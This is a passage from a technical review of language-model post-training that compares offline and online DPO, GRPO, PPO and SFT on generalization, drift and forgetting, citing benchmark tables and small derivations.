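| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
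| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates closed the gap in mathematics. On user requests, the semi-online run that refreshed its samples every 10 updates scored about 2 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval and 7 points below it on Arena-Hard, though the Arena-Hard difference was less than 1 point with an older GPT-4 model as the judge. The run that refreshed every 5 updates scored about 4 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval.

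The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the choice between offline and online DPO. GRPO did worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval and better on Arena-Hard, but with the older judge, online DPO did better on both. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss that used every correct and incorrect response in a group, and tried combining that loss with GRPO's, but neither made a substantial difference.

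These results are compatible with Swamy and colleagues' argument about redundant labels, because the answer checker and the ready-made reward model added outside information each time they scored a fresh response. The online runs therefore received more outside information than the offline run, as well as fresher samples. In some of the DPO runs, the reference model also changed along with the model being trained, which let the trained model drift further from its starting point. The standard errors in the mathematics results cover variation between sampled answers, so they don't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

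Online training had its own side effects. In mathematics, the policies became much more certain of each next token in every run except the offline one. The measurement might have missed a similar change there because the text came from the unchanged starting model. The policies' responses in mathematics also sometimes collapsed to a very short length, especially when the reference model stayed fixed. On user requests, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

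### When other models' responses work better

Fresh samples are less useful if the policy can't yet write anything worth learning from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the model itself, and the same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval:

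| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already gone through preference training at Meta, always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Zephyr did better with UltraFeedback at first and with its own responses later. Reversing this order lowered its score by 11 points, although both orders used one round of each kind of data. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback throughout, but its scores were so low that differences of a point or two may be noise.

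Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first the model has learned little about what people prefer, so it learns more from varied responses from other sources than from its own weak ones. Later it can write good responses itself and benefits from comparing them.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether Zephyr's gain in the second round came from using its own responses. Zephyr reached 33.3% with its own responses, 29.3% with responses written by Llama 3, and 23.8% with another round of UltraFeedback. Llama 3's responses, though still off-policy, therefore produced more than half of the advantage over UltraFeedback. They were better than UltraFeedback's responses but less varied, so Sun and colleagues attribute their effect to quality.

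*CroCo* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about quality. It reports that the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. When aya-3B, a smaller model, wrote the responses instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data and rules out its quality, because the same kind of data had worked well for aya-3B itself. But that doesn't show the data is good enough to teach a model three times as large. Responses from a stronger model would have been a better test.

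In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response mattered much more than the quality of the rejected one. They sorted several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on different combinations. With the worst response always rejected, raising the chosen response from low quality to the best increased the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response they rejected.

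This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that strong responses barely helped offline training. The experiments differed in the loss, model size and the distance between the data and the starting policy, any of which could explain the difference in results.

Pan and colleagues also show that sampling only the *rejected* responses from the current policy adds very little. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

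−β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) )

Early in training, the margin is close to zero and σ(−margin) is about 1/2. If y_r is sampled from the policy, ∇ log π(y_r|x) averages to zero, for the same reason that K1 in the loss gives no KL penalty. The DPO gradient is then β/2 times the SFT gradient on the chosen response, plus smaller terms that include a KL penalty. So this kind of online DPO is close to SFT as long as β is small. In the experiments, it scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same chosen responses. Fresh samples can have a larger effect when the chosen responses also come from the policy, as in the experiments of Tang, Swamy and Lanchantin and their colleagues.

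A small share of on-policy data still helped when the rest of the data was good. Replacing 10% of a high-quality dataset with on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, while the same change to a low-quality dataset raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. Using 20% was no better than 10%. With the high-quality data, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points, so general helpfulness can improve while performance on other measures declines.

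### When to use fresh samples

Fresh samples help most when the policy has to write responses that it rarely writes at first and a reward model can recognize those responses. For some preference datasets, neither fresh samples nor a contrastive loss is necessary. On Chat Arena, for example, SFT on the recorded winners improved the policy at least as efficiently as the online version did.

If other models wrote the recorded responses, even one batch of the policy's own samples may help, as it did in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments. If the policy wrote them, another batch from the same policy adds little, and the benefit comes from sampling again after the policy has changed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports repeated sampling by proving that, with large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO can improve the coverage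 of the data for the next round, whereas the coverage argument for PPO over DPO treated coverage as fixed.

**Stage of training.** Sun and colleagues suggest a simple test that doesn't require a training run. A preference model compares the policy's responses with the dataset's responses to the same prompts. If the policy wins more than half the comparisons, they recommend training on its own responses, and otherwise on the dataset. (Their written formula for the score reverses the two counts, but their decision rule and results fit this version.)

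Llama 3 won 62% of the comparisons at the start and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr rose from 40% to 66% after a round on UltraFeedback, which correctly predicted that it should switch to its own responses. The test failed for Zephyr after a round on its own responses, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from UltraFeedback (8.5 points, compared with 5.5 from its own responses). Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B both won fewer than half and did better with UltraFeedback, as predicted.

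**Staleness.** Samples don't have to be completely fresh. Shuffling the online pairs slightly barely changed Tang and colleagues' results, though heavier shuffling made them worse. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, samples up to 100 updates old did no harm. On user requests, refreshing only every 100 updates made training too unstable to use, but the 1,000 prompts lasted for only 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on each stale pair about three times before the next refresh.

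Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could take eight gradient steps on the same samples without harm, probably because clipping removes responses whose probability has changed too much. A method that repeatedly trained on the best of several samples improved with two steps per sample but got worse with many more. The number of updates alone is therefore a poor measure of how stale the samples are, since a learning rate ten times as high can move the policy much further in the same number of updates. Measuring the KL divergence between the current policy and the copy that generated the samples is safer.

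## Testing on tasks and prompts unlike the training data

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on prompts similar to those in training, and Tang and colleagues used the training prompts themselves. But users will also give a model tasks and instructions that its training didn't cover. *Out-of-distribution* tests measure how well a model handles these, and their results are often summarized as showing that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. The experiments behind this claim compare SFT with RLVR, where a program checks each answer. They don't compare DPO with PPO on human preferences, so their conclusions apply only partly to that choice.

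### Cards and street directions

The claim comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, who trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must write an equation that uses each of four card values once and equals 24. The other is a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through a city, one move at a time. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

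All runs start from a model that has already had some SFT. One run then continues SFT on expert answers, while another switches to PPO with rewards from a program that checks the answers. These two runs use the same amount of compute.

The test then changes a rule, and the prompt states the new one. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. In navigation, the model trains on compass directions such as "north" and is tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests keep the rules and change what the model sees. The card model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones, and the navigation model trains in New York and is tested on routes in nine cities around the world.

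The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the changed conditions. The two rows on directions give the percentage of individual moves that were correct, and the other rows give the percentage of whole problems.

| Change in the test | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
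| Directions (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

PPO improved on the starting model in every row and SFT made it worse, but some of the changes are small. The city test has only 18 routes, of which the starting model completed 3, SFT 2 and PPO 14. PPO's gain on the new card values is only about 3 points. With images and relative directions, neither method completed more than 1% of routes, because one wrong move makes the whole route fail.

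In the card game, the model gets up to five attempts and is told after each one whether it was wrong. PPO also had the advantage of training in this format, while the main SFT runs trained on single correct answers. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, PPO's gain on the new card values was 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points with ten attempts. Much of what PPO learned may therefore have been how to use feedback. However, a model trained with SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback still got worse at the new rule.

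PPO needed a suitable starting point too. Without any SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward, and every PPO run failed. PPO also failed when it started from a model that had had so much SFT that it got less than 1% of moves right with the new directions.

The paper's example prompt for the new card values also contradicts itself. It gives face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format still gives them the value 10. This may be a misprint, but if the actual test prompts contained the same line, it would have made the new rule harder to follow.

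### The frozen prompt

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler reason for SFT's failure. If every training prompt states the same rule, the model can ignore that part of the prompt. They repeated the card game with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

In Sokoban, the models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. After SFT, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

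Lin and colleagues tested whether Qwen had lost the skill or was ignoring the new command names. The prompt asked for numbers, but the program accepted only the old commands. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time, so it was still solving the puzzles but answering with the old commands.

The remedy was to vary the prompts. Each Sokoban training example used four random words as commands and defined them in the prompt. Success with numbers rose to 89%, and success on the fake test fell to zero. In the card game, the value of the face cards varied between examples. Penalizing drift from the base model during SFT also helped, but less.

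Varied prompts did little to improve performance on harder problems, so Lin and colleagues also replaced the answers alone with *chain-of-thought* solutions, which include the reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen, in percent. The hard Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, hard | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11–13 | Five cards |
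|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| + varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| + varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| GRPO | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Lin and colleagues are right that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported with renamed commands, but wrong about the original card test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. On that test, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7%. The training examples never used values above 10, so the model had to calculate with unfamiliar numbers as well as follow a new rule. The larger improvement came from written-out reasoning.

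That reasoning came from another model, Qwen3 8B, after RL training on the same task, with incorrect solutions filtered out. SFT therefore matched or beat GRPO by imitating an RL-trained model. The GRPO runs started from just ten steps of SFT on chain-of-thought data and apparently didn't use the varied prompts. For Llama, GRPO reached only 43% on the familiar version of Sokoban, so it had hardly learned the task before being tested on unfamiliar versions. GRPO kept one clear lead, solving 37% of the five-card problems, compared with 23% for the best SFT model.

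Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score across the test conditions, so the figures are optimistic for all the methods. Still, the fake test is convincing evidence that a model can score zero on a new rule without having lost the underlying skill.

### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general reasoning benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science, medicine and planning. GRPO raised its average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on the general benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

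SFT on one correct response per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the general benchmarks. The result depended on who wrote the responses:

- a stronger model, Qwen3 14B: 34.9
- the GRPO-trained model: 38.7
- a mixture with 70% from the GRPO-trained model and 30% from Qwen3 14B: 40.1

Hou and colleagues gave SFT more data because GRPO had learned from eight responses to each problem. Before that, they tried a smaller set of about 10,000 examples, limited to problems that GRPO had solved at least once. This improved general reasoning without hurting mathematics. GRPO does some of this filtering automatically. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they get equal rewards, so there are no advantages to learn from. The same is true if all eight are correct. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also narrowed the gap by filtering the SFT data, for models that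 handle images and text.

SFT came close to GRPO on the general benchmarks when trained on 39,623 correct responses, the same number GRPO had produced during training. Adding 98,641 incorrect responses brought SFT's average score to 43.7, about the same as GRPO's 43.8. The average rose to 44.4 when Qwen3 14B supplied 10% of the data.

That last lead is too small to show that SFT overtook GRPO. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.6, as large as the lead. Each method was also trained only once. In a repeat with Qwen3 8B, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5.

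SFT benefits from imitating wrong answers, perhaps because much of their reasoning is sound. Two larger models rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of a sample of these answers. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with correct ones made little difference (the average was 43.4). Repeating a smaller set of responses to match the compute worked less well, so the benefit came from having more distinct responses.

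The source of the responses still mattered at this scale. SFT averaged only 36.7 when all 138,000 responses came from Qwen3 14B, and it matched GRPO only when most of the data came from the GRPO-trained model. The experiment therefore shows that the SFT loss can produce equally good generalization with the right data, but getting that data still required RL.

### Lost ability or lost answer format?

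Two benchmarks strongly affect these averages. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with up to ten options per question, and MMLU-Pro+ is a variant of it. Some SFT models scored close to 1% on both. The table shows the models trained on one response per problem, with the average recalculated without these two benchmarks.

| | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of all 12 | Average of the other 10 |
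|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 21.3 | 15.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3 14B responses | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

A model that had forgotten everything could still score about 10% by guessing at random among ten options, so a score of 1% suggests that the grading program found no valid answer in most of the responses. The model might have used the wrong answer format or run out of space before answering. The same SFT model scored 75% on MATH500, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 22.7% before training to 27.3% after, so it had probably lost the expected answer format rather than its knowledge.

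The starting model may have had a milder form of the same problem, since it scored near chance on MMLU-Pro. If so, part of GRPO's gain in "general reasoning" comes from learning to finish with an answer that the program can read. Nearly 90% of the total gain came from four of the 12 benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and the planning test ACPBench. On five of the other eight, GRPO changed the score by no more than one point.

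When the two MMLU-Pro tests are excluded, SFT on the 70/30 mixture tied with GRPO even with only one response per problem. The larger datasets may have been needed mainly to fix the answer format. Regrading the responses with a more lenient program would help settle this. Li compared strict and lenient graders and found that the choice can have a large effect on scores.

Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that larger datasets contain more of the rare methods for solving problems. They had another model label the methods in each response and found 138. One response per problem from the GRPO-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight responses per problem covered 132. When they removed responses that used rare methods, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers using such methods fell from 108 to 40. But this evidence also comes from the MMLU-Pro tests, where a well-reasoned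 answer in an unreadable format counts as wrong.

A format failure still matters to a user whose software expects a particular kind of answer, but it needs a different fix from a loss of knowledge. A single average score doesn't separate the two.

### Why exploration might help

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains theoretically why RL might generalize better. It treats planning as finding a path through a network of points. A very small transformer learns from example paths between some pairs of points and must then find paths between other pairs.

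Suppose that the model's next step depends only on its current point j and its target t. The best solution for SFT is then to copy the frequencies in the data:

P(next = k | t, j) = N(t, j, k) / Σ N(t, j, k′)

Here N(t, j, k) is the number of times that a path to t goes from j to k, and the sum runs over all possible next steps k′. If paths to T go from A to B three times and from A to C once, the model will choose B 75% of the time. If no path to T passes through A, the SFT loss doesn't determine what the model should do there. The data might include a step from A to B and another from B to T, but the SFT loss doesn't train the model to combine them.

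*Policy gradient* is the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. If valid paths earn a reward of 1, invalid paths earn 0 and there is no KL penalty, its loss is the same as the SFT loss on the valid paths the policy has just generated. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from the data. The policy tries new paths and learns from the valid ones, including some that were missing from the original examples. In the experiments, further SFT on the old examples reduced accuracy on new pairs of points, while policy gradient improved it. Hou and colleagues similarly found that SFT can match GRPO when it has similar data.

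However, exploration doesn't last. Suppose that a policy always finds a valid path and chooses equally often between two routes. Every sample earns a reward of 1, so each update makes the sampled route more likely. The updates cancel out on average, but if one route happens to be sampled more often, nothing restores the even split. The probabilities drift until the policy almost always samples the same route. In the experiments, the policy ended up with a single path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. GRPO should avoid this drift once every answer is correct, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

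A KL penalty keeps more of the variety. With a penalty of strength λ, the probability of a next step k settles at zero or in proportion to

π_ref(k) · exp( p(k) / λ )

where p(k) is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path. This has the same form as the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO. Valid steps that the reference model rarely takes stay possible, but they can't become very common, so the penalty also limits accuracy.

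Hou and colleagues prove that RL spreads probability evenly over all the correct answers, which seems to be the opposite result. But their proof uses a single exact update from a perfectly balanced starting point, so it leaves out the randomness of sampling that causes the loss of variety in repeated training.

Wang, Shen and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains a model to predict the future reward of each possible step. Q-learning preserved the variety of paths and worked about as well on paths from the base model as on fresh ones when individual steps were rewarded, but it failed almost completely when only the finished path was rewarded. A model can therefore generalize on this task without fresh samples if the loss and the rewards suit old data.

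*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL mainly improves a model's judgment about when to revise an answer. On arithmetic problems, RL improved this judgment more than it improved the model's first answers. This fits with the larger gains Chu and colleagues found when PPO allowed more attempts.

The paper's explanation of why SFT doesn't teach this skill is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues argue that SFT gives too much weight to long stretches of reasoning and too little to the brief decision to revise, while a reward weights the two equally. But policy gradient also sums its updates over tokens, and with rewards of 0 and 1 it has the same loss as SFT on correct samples. The imbalance should therefore affect both methods.

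### From checked answers to learned preferences

The argument about exploration applies only partly to PPO with a reward model, because a checking program can confirm that a new path is valid, while a reward model has to extrapolate and may steer the policy towards outputs that it mistakenly scores too highly.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early test with learned rewards, compared SFT with PPO on summarization and instruction following. The summarization models, for example, were trained on forum posts and tested on news articles. PPO generalized better than SFT, especially when the test was further from the training data. So the advantage of RL doesn't depend entirely on having a program that checks answers. But PPO also used human comparisons that the SFT model never saw, and the study didn't include DPO.

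When Kirk and colleagues sampled several responses to the same prompt, PPO's were also much more alike than SFT's in both wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore the variety, although the planning theory suggests that it should. Less variety is a drawback for a user who wants several different ideas, even if each response is better on average.

DPO can also generalize better than SFT. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared the two on equal amounts of data, training SFT on the chosen responses from the DPO pairs. DPO learned more slowly at first but did better on tests that required an unfamiliar answer format, and a combination of the two losses generalized best. DPO did this without sampling new responses during training, so the rejected responses or the contrastive loss may account for some of the advantage usually credited to RL. PPO's advantage over SFT on new tasks therefore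 doesn't imply that it beats DPO.

There is much less direct evidence on DPO and online methods. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that DPO generalizes less well when the preference data has limited coverage. It supports this with the same GPT-4 result on HH-RLHF that Xu and colleagues give, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, so the result doesn't test performance on a new task.

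Ivison and colleagues come closer, because they trained models on HH-RLHF's chatbot conversations and also tested them on coding and reasoning. PPO scored higher than DPO on both, but by less than 2 points, a gap small enough that retraining could change the result.

Online training can also do worse if its judge is unreliable on new responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a variant of DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on preference labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Offline training consistently did better than online. As the larger model changed, its responses became less like those the smaller model had learned to judge.

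Preferences can also differ in ways that card games and mathematics problems don't test. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes changes in the group of users, in the prompts they write, and in which response they prefer for a given prompt. The experiments with checked answers vary only the prompt, because the correct answer, such as a total of 24 in the card game, is the same for every user. A model trained on one group's preferences may handle new prompts from that group well but still give answers that another group dislikes.

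Researchers could test DPO and PPO directly by training both on the same preference pairs and holding back one type of task, such as medical questions. They should include online DPO, to separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss, and vary the wording of the training instructions so that the result doesn't depend on one fixed prompt. The human or AI judges for the held-out tasks should have had no part in labelling the training data, so that shared biases don't favour PPO.

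## Measuring drift, forgetting and over-optimization

Training a model on one task can change how it handles other tasks. To detect such changes, researchers retest the model on things it could already do, and call a lower score *forgetting*. They also measure *drift*, which is how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A forgetting test only detects losses in the abilities it covers. Measuring drift doesn't require choosing which abilities to test, but it doesn't show whether the change was harmful.

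### How drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that drift on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. The solutions used for SFT came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

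Six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming tested the language models for forgetting. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as GRPO improved the model on the new task, but they fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

The drift measure is

E( Σ π_ref(y|x) · log( π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ) )

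where E averages over prompts x from the new task, the sum runs over responses y, π_ref is the starting model and π the trained one. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the starting model and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. It needs no data from the old tasks.

The 96% fit mentioned earlier came from an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to label pictures of digits and clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, with any answer of the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT taught it one arbitrary set of correct answers, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing.

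Other measures predicted forgetting less well in this network. KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the trained model's answers, explained 93% of the variation. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. Changes in the network's internal activations explained about half.

They also worked out which labels would make the network always correct with the least drift. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL). In another test, SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on which answers a model learns to give, and that the loss function matters mainly because it influences which answers those are.

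### The nearest correct policy

A small example shows why on-policy training might favour nearby solutions. Suppose that a question has two correct answers. The starting model gives answer 1 with probability 0.3, answer 2 with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Many policies are always correct, but they aren't equally far away:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
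| Original ratio kept | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The first and last values come from

- 0.75 × log( 0.75 / 0.3 ) + 0.25 × log( 0.25 / 0.1 ) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92
- 1 × log( 1 / 0.1 ) = log 10 ≈ 2.30

In 100 samples, the starting model gives answer 1 about 30 times and answer 2 about 10 times, both correct, and wrong answers the other 60 times. An online method that discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest moves the model toward a 75:25 mix of answers 1 and 2, which is the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. SFT on a teacher that always gives answer 2 moves the model toward a policy that is two and a half times as far away and no more accurate.

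Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the nearest always-correct distribution, and that repeating this process leads to the nearest always-correct policy the model can represent. The second proof assumes that each round of training fits its target almost exactly and that the representable policies form a mathematically convenient family, which a neural network's policies generally don't.

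The first assumption matters even in the example. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer and takes small gradient steps. At first, answer 1's score rises three times as fast as answer 2's, because the model samples it three times as often. The ratio of their probabilities rises above 3:1, and the policy moves towards always giving answer 1. That is no longer the nearest solution, but at a distance of 1.20 it is still much closer than the teacher's.

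The KL values in the table average over the trained policy's answers, whereas the forgetting measure averages over the starting model's. Averaged the second way, KL is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer, because the starting model sometimes does. If both policies are still wrong 1% of the time, and the one imitating the teacher also gives answer 1 with 1% probability, KL is finite. Treating all wrong answers as one, it is 2.09 for the policy that kept the original ratio and 3.25 for the imitator, the same order as in the table.

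Training on fresh samples can still move a model far from its starting point if the training signal pushes it there. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses on-policy self-distillation, in which the model, as student, writes a response and a copy of it with extra information acts as the teacher. The paper divides drift into the amount needed to reach a given accuracy, which is 2.09 in the example, and the amount added by changing which correct or wrong answers the model tends to give. A teacher that favours answer 2 adds the second kind of drift even if the student writes every response. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a related point about SFT. It proves, for a simple classifier, that training on correct answers can still cause forgetting when it also teaches an arbitrary style.

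Online methods also differ from SFT in that they can learn from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference in forgetting, using the four algorithms described earlier. On the chemistry task, REINFORCE without negative examples behaved like GRPO, and SimPO, which has negative examples but a fixed dataset, behaved like SFT. This suggests that the difference comes from the source of the samples, not from the negative examples. But SimPO's responses came from other models, so the result doesn't show how much a model would forget after offline training on pairs of its own responses.

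### How fresh the samples need to be

*Retaining by Doing* also concludes that on-policy data explains why reinforcement learning forgets less. Its experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the change in points on the training task, followed by the average change on other tasks:

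| | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty did matter for the Llama models on instruction following, which is the one exception to the paper's case that the penalty doesn't explain the difference in forgetting. The paper's case against the advantage estimate is weaker. REINFORCE, which doesn't use an advantage estimate, learned much less than GRPO on Countdown, so there was less learning to cause forgetting. On instruction following, it learned about as much as GRPO but forgot more than twice as much.

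The paper also varied how often SFT received new samples. *Self-SFT* trains on correct answers that the starting model wrote before training. In the example above, its target would be the 75:25 mix, so the theory predicts little drift. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's responses. Its drift was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. One possible reason is that the model overfit the dataset, which held at most five answers to each question.

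Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. This version of SFT reached about the same accuracy as training on the larger model's responses, with mild forgetting or none. SFT on the responses from a GRPO run also worked well, though it learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than GRPO, much as Shenfeld and colleagues found.

The link between drift and forgetting was weaker here. Across 18 runs with two small models, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Drift values from different tasks were hard to compare. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points at a drift of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, but only 0.9 points at a drift of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown. Within a task, GRPO always had the lowest drift and the least forgetting, but drift often did not predict which of the two kinds of SFT caused more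 forgetting.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* simulates a policy as a probability curve with one bump for old knowledge and another for the new task. The RL-like objective could move the second bump to its target and leave the first in place, while the SFT-like objective took probability from the old bump. When the curve had only one bump, the RL-like objective caused slightly more forgetting than the SFT-like one. It also began to cause forgetting with two bumps when the target was far away.

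### The learning rate

Much of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from its settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of the Llama experiments from *Retaining by Doing* with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, using three seeds for each setting. The numbers are again the change on the training task and on the other tasks:

| | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
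|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

For the larger model, gentler SFT kept old skills about as well as GRPO, although GRPO learned to follow instructions better. For the smaller model, GRPO still forgot less than SFT. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at only one setting per experiment, so tuning it might increase its advantage.

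The original settings are uncertain. Joshi and colleagues took the 8B model's SFT learning rate of 0.00005 from the training script released with *Retaining by Doing*, but the paper itself gives a rate ten times lower. *Retaining by Doing* also reports that the model learned too little when Self-SFT used a lower rate. Joshi and colleagues may have had more success because their smaller batches gave the model more updates in the same number of epochs.

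On-policy data still helped in some of their other experiments. They compared SFT with a form of on-policy self-distillation on Qwen 2.5 7B. When they allowed an average loss of at most 3 points on older tasks, the two methods learned chemistry and tool use equally well, but on US bar exam questions SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though both methods caused severe forgetting at the highest rates.

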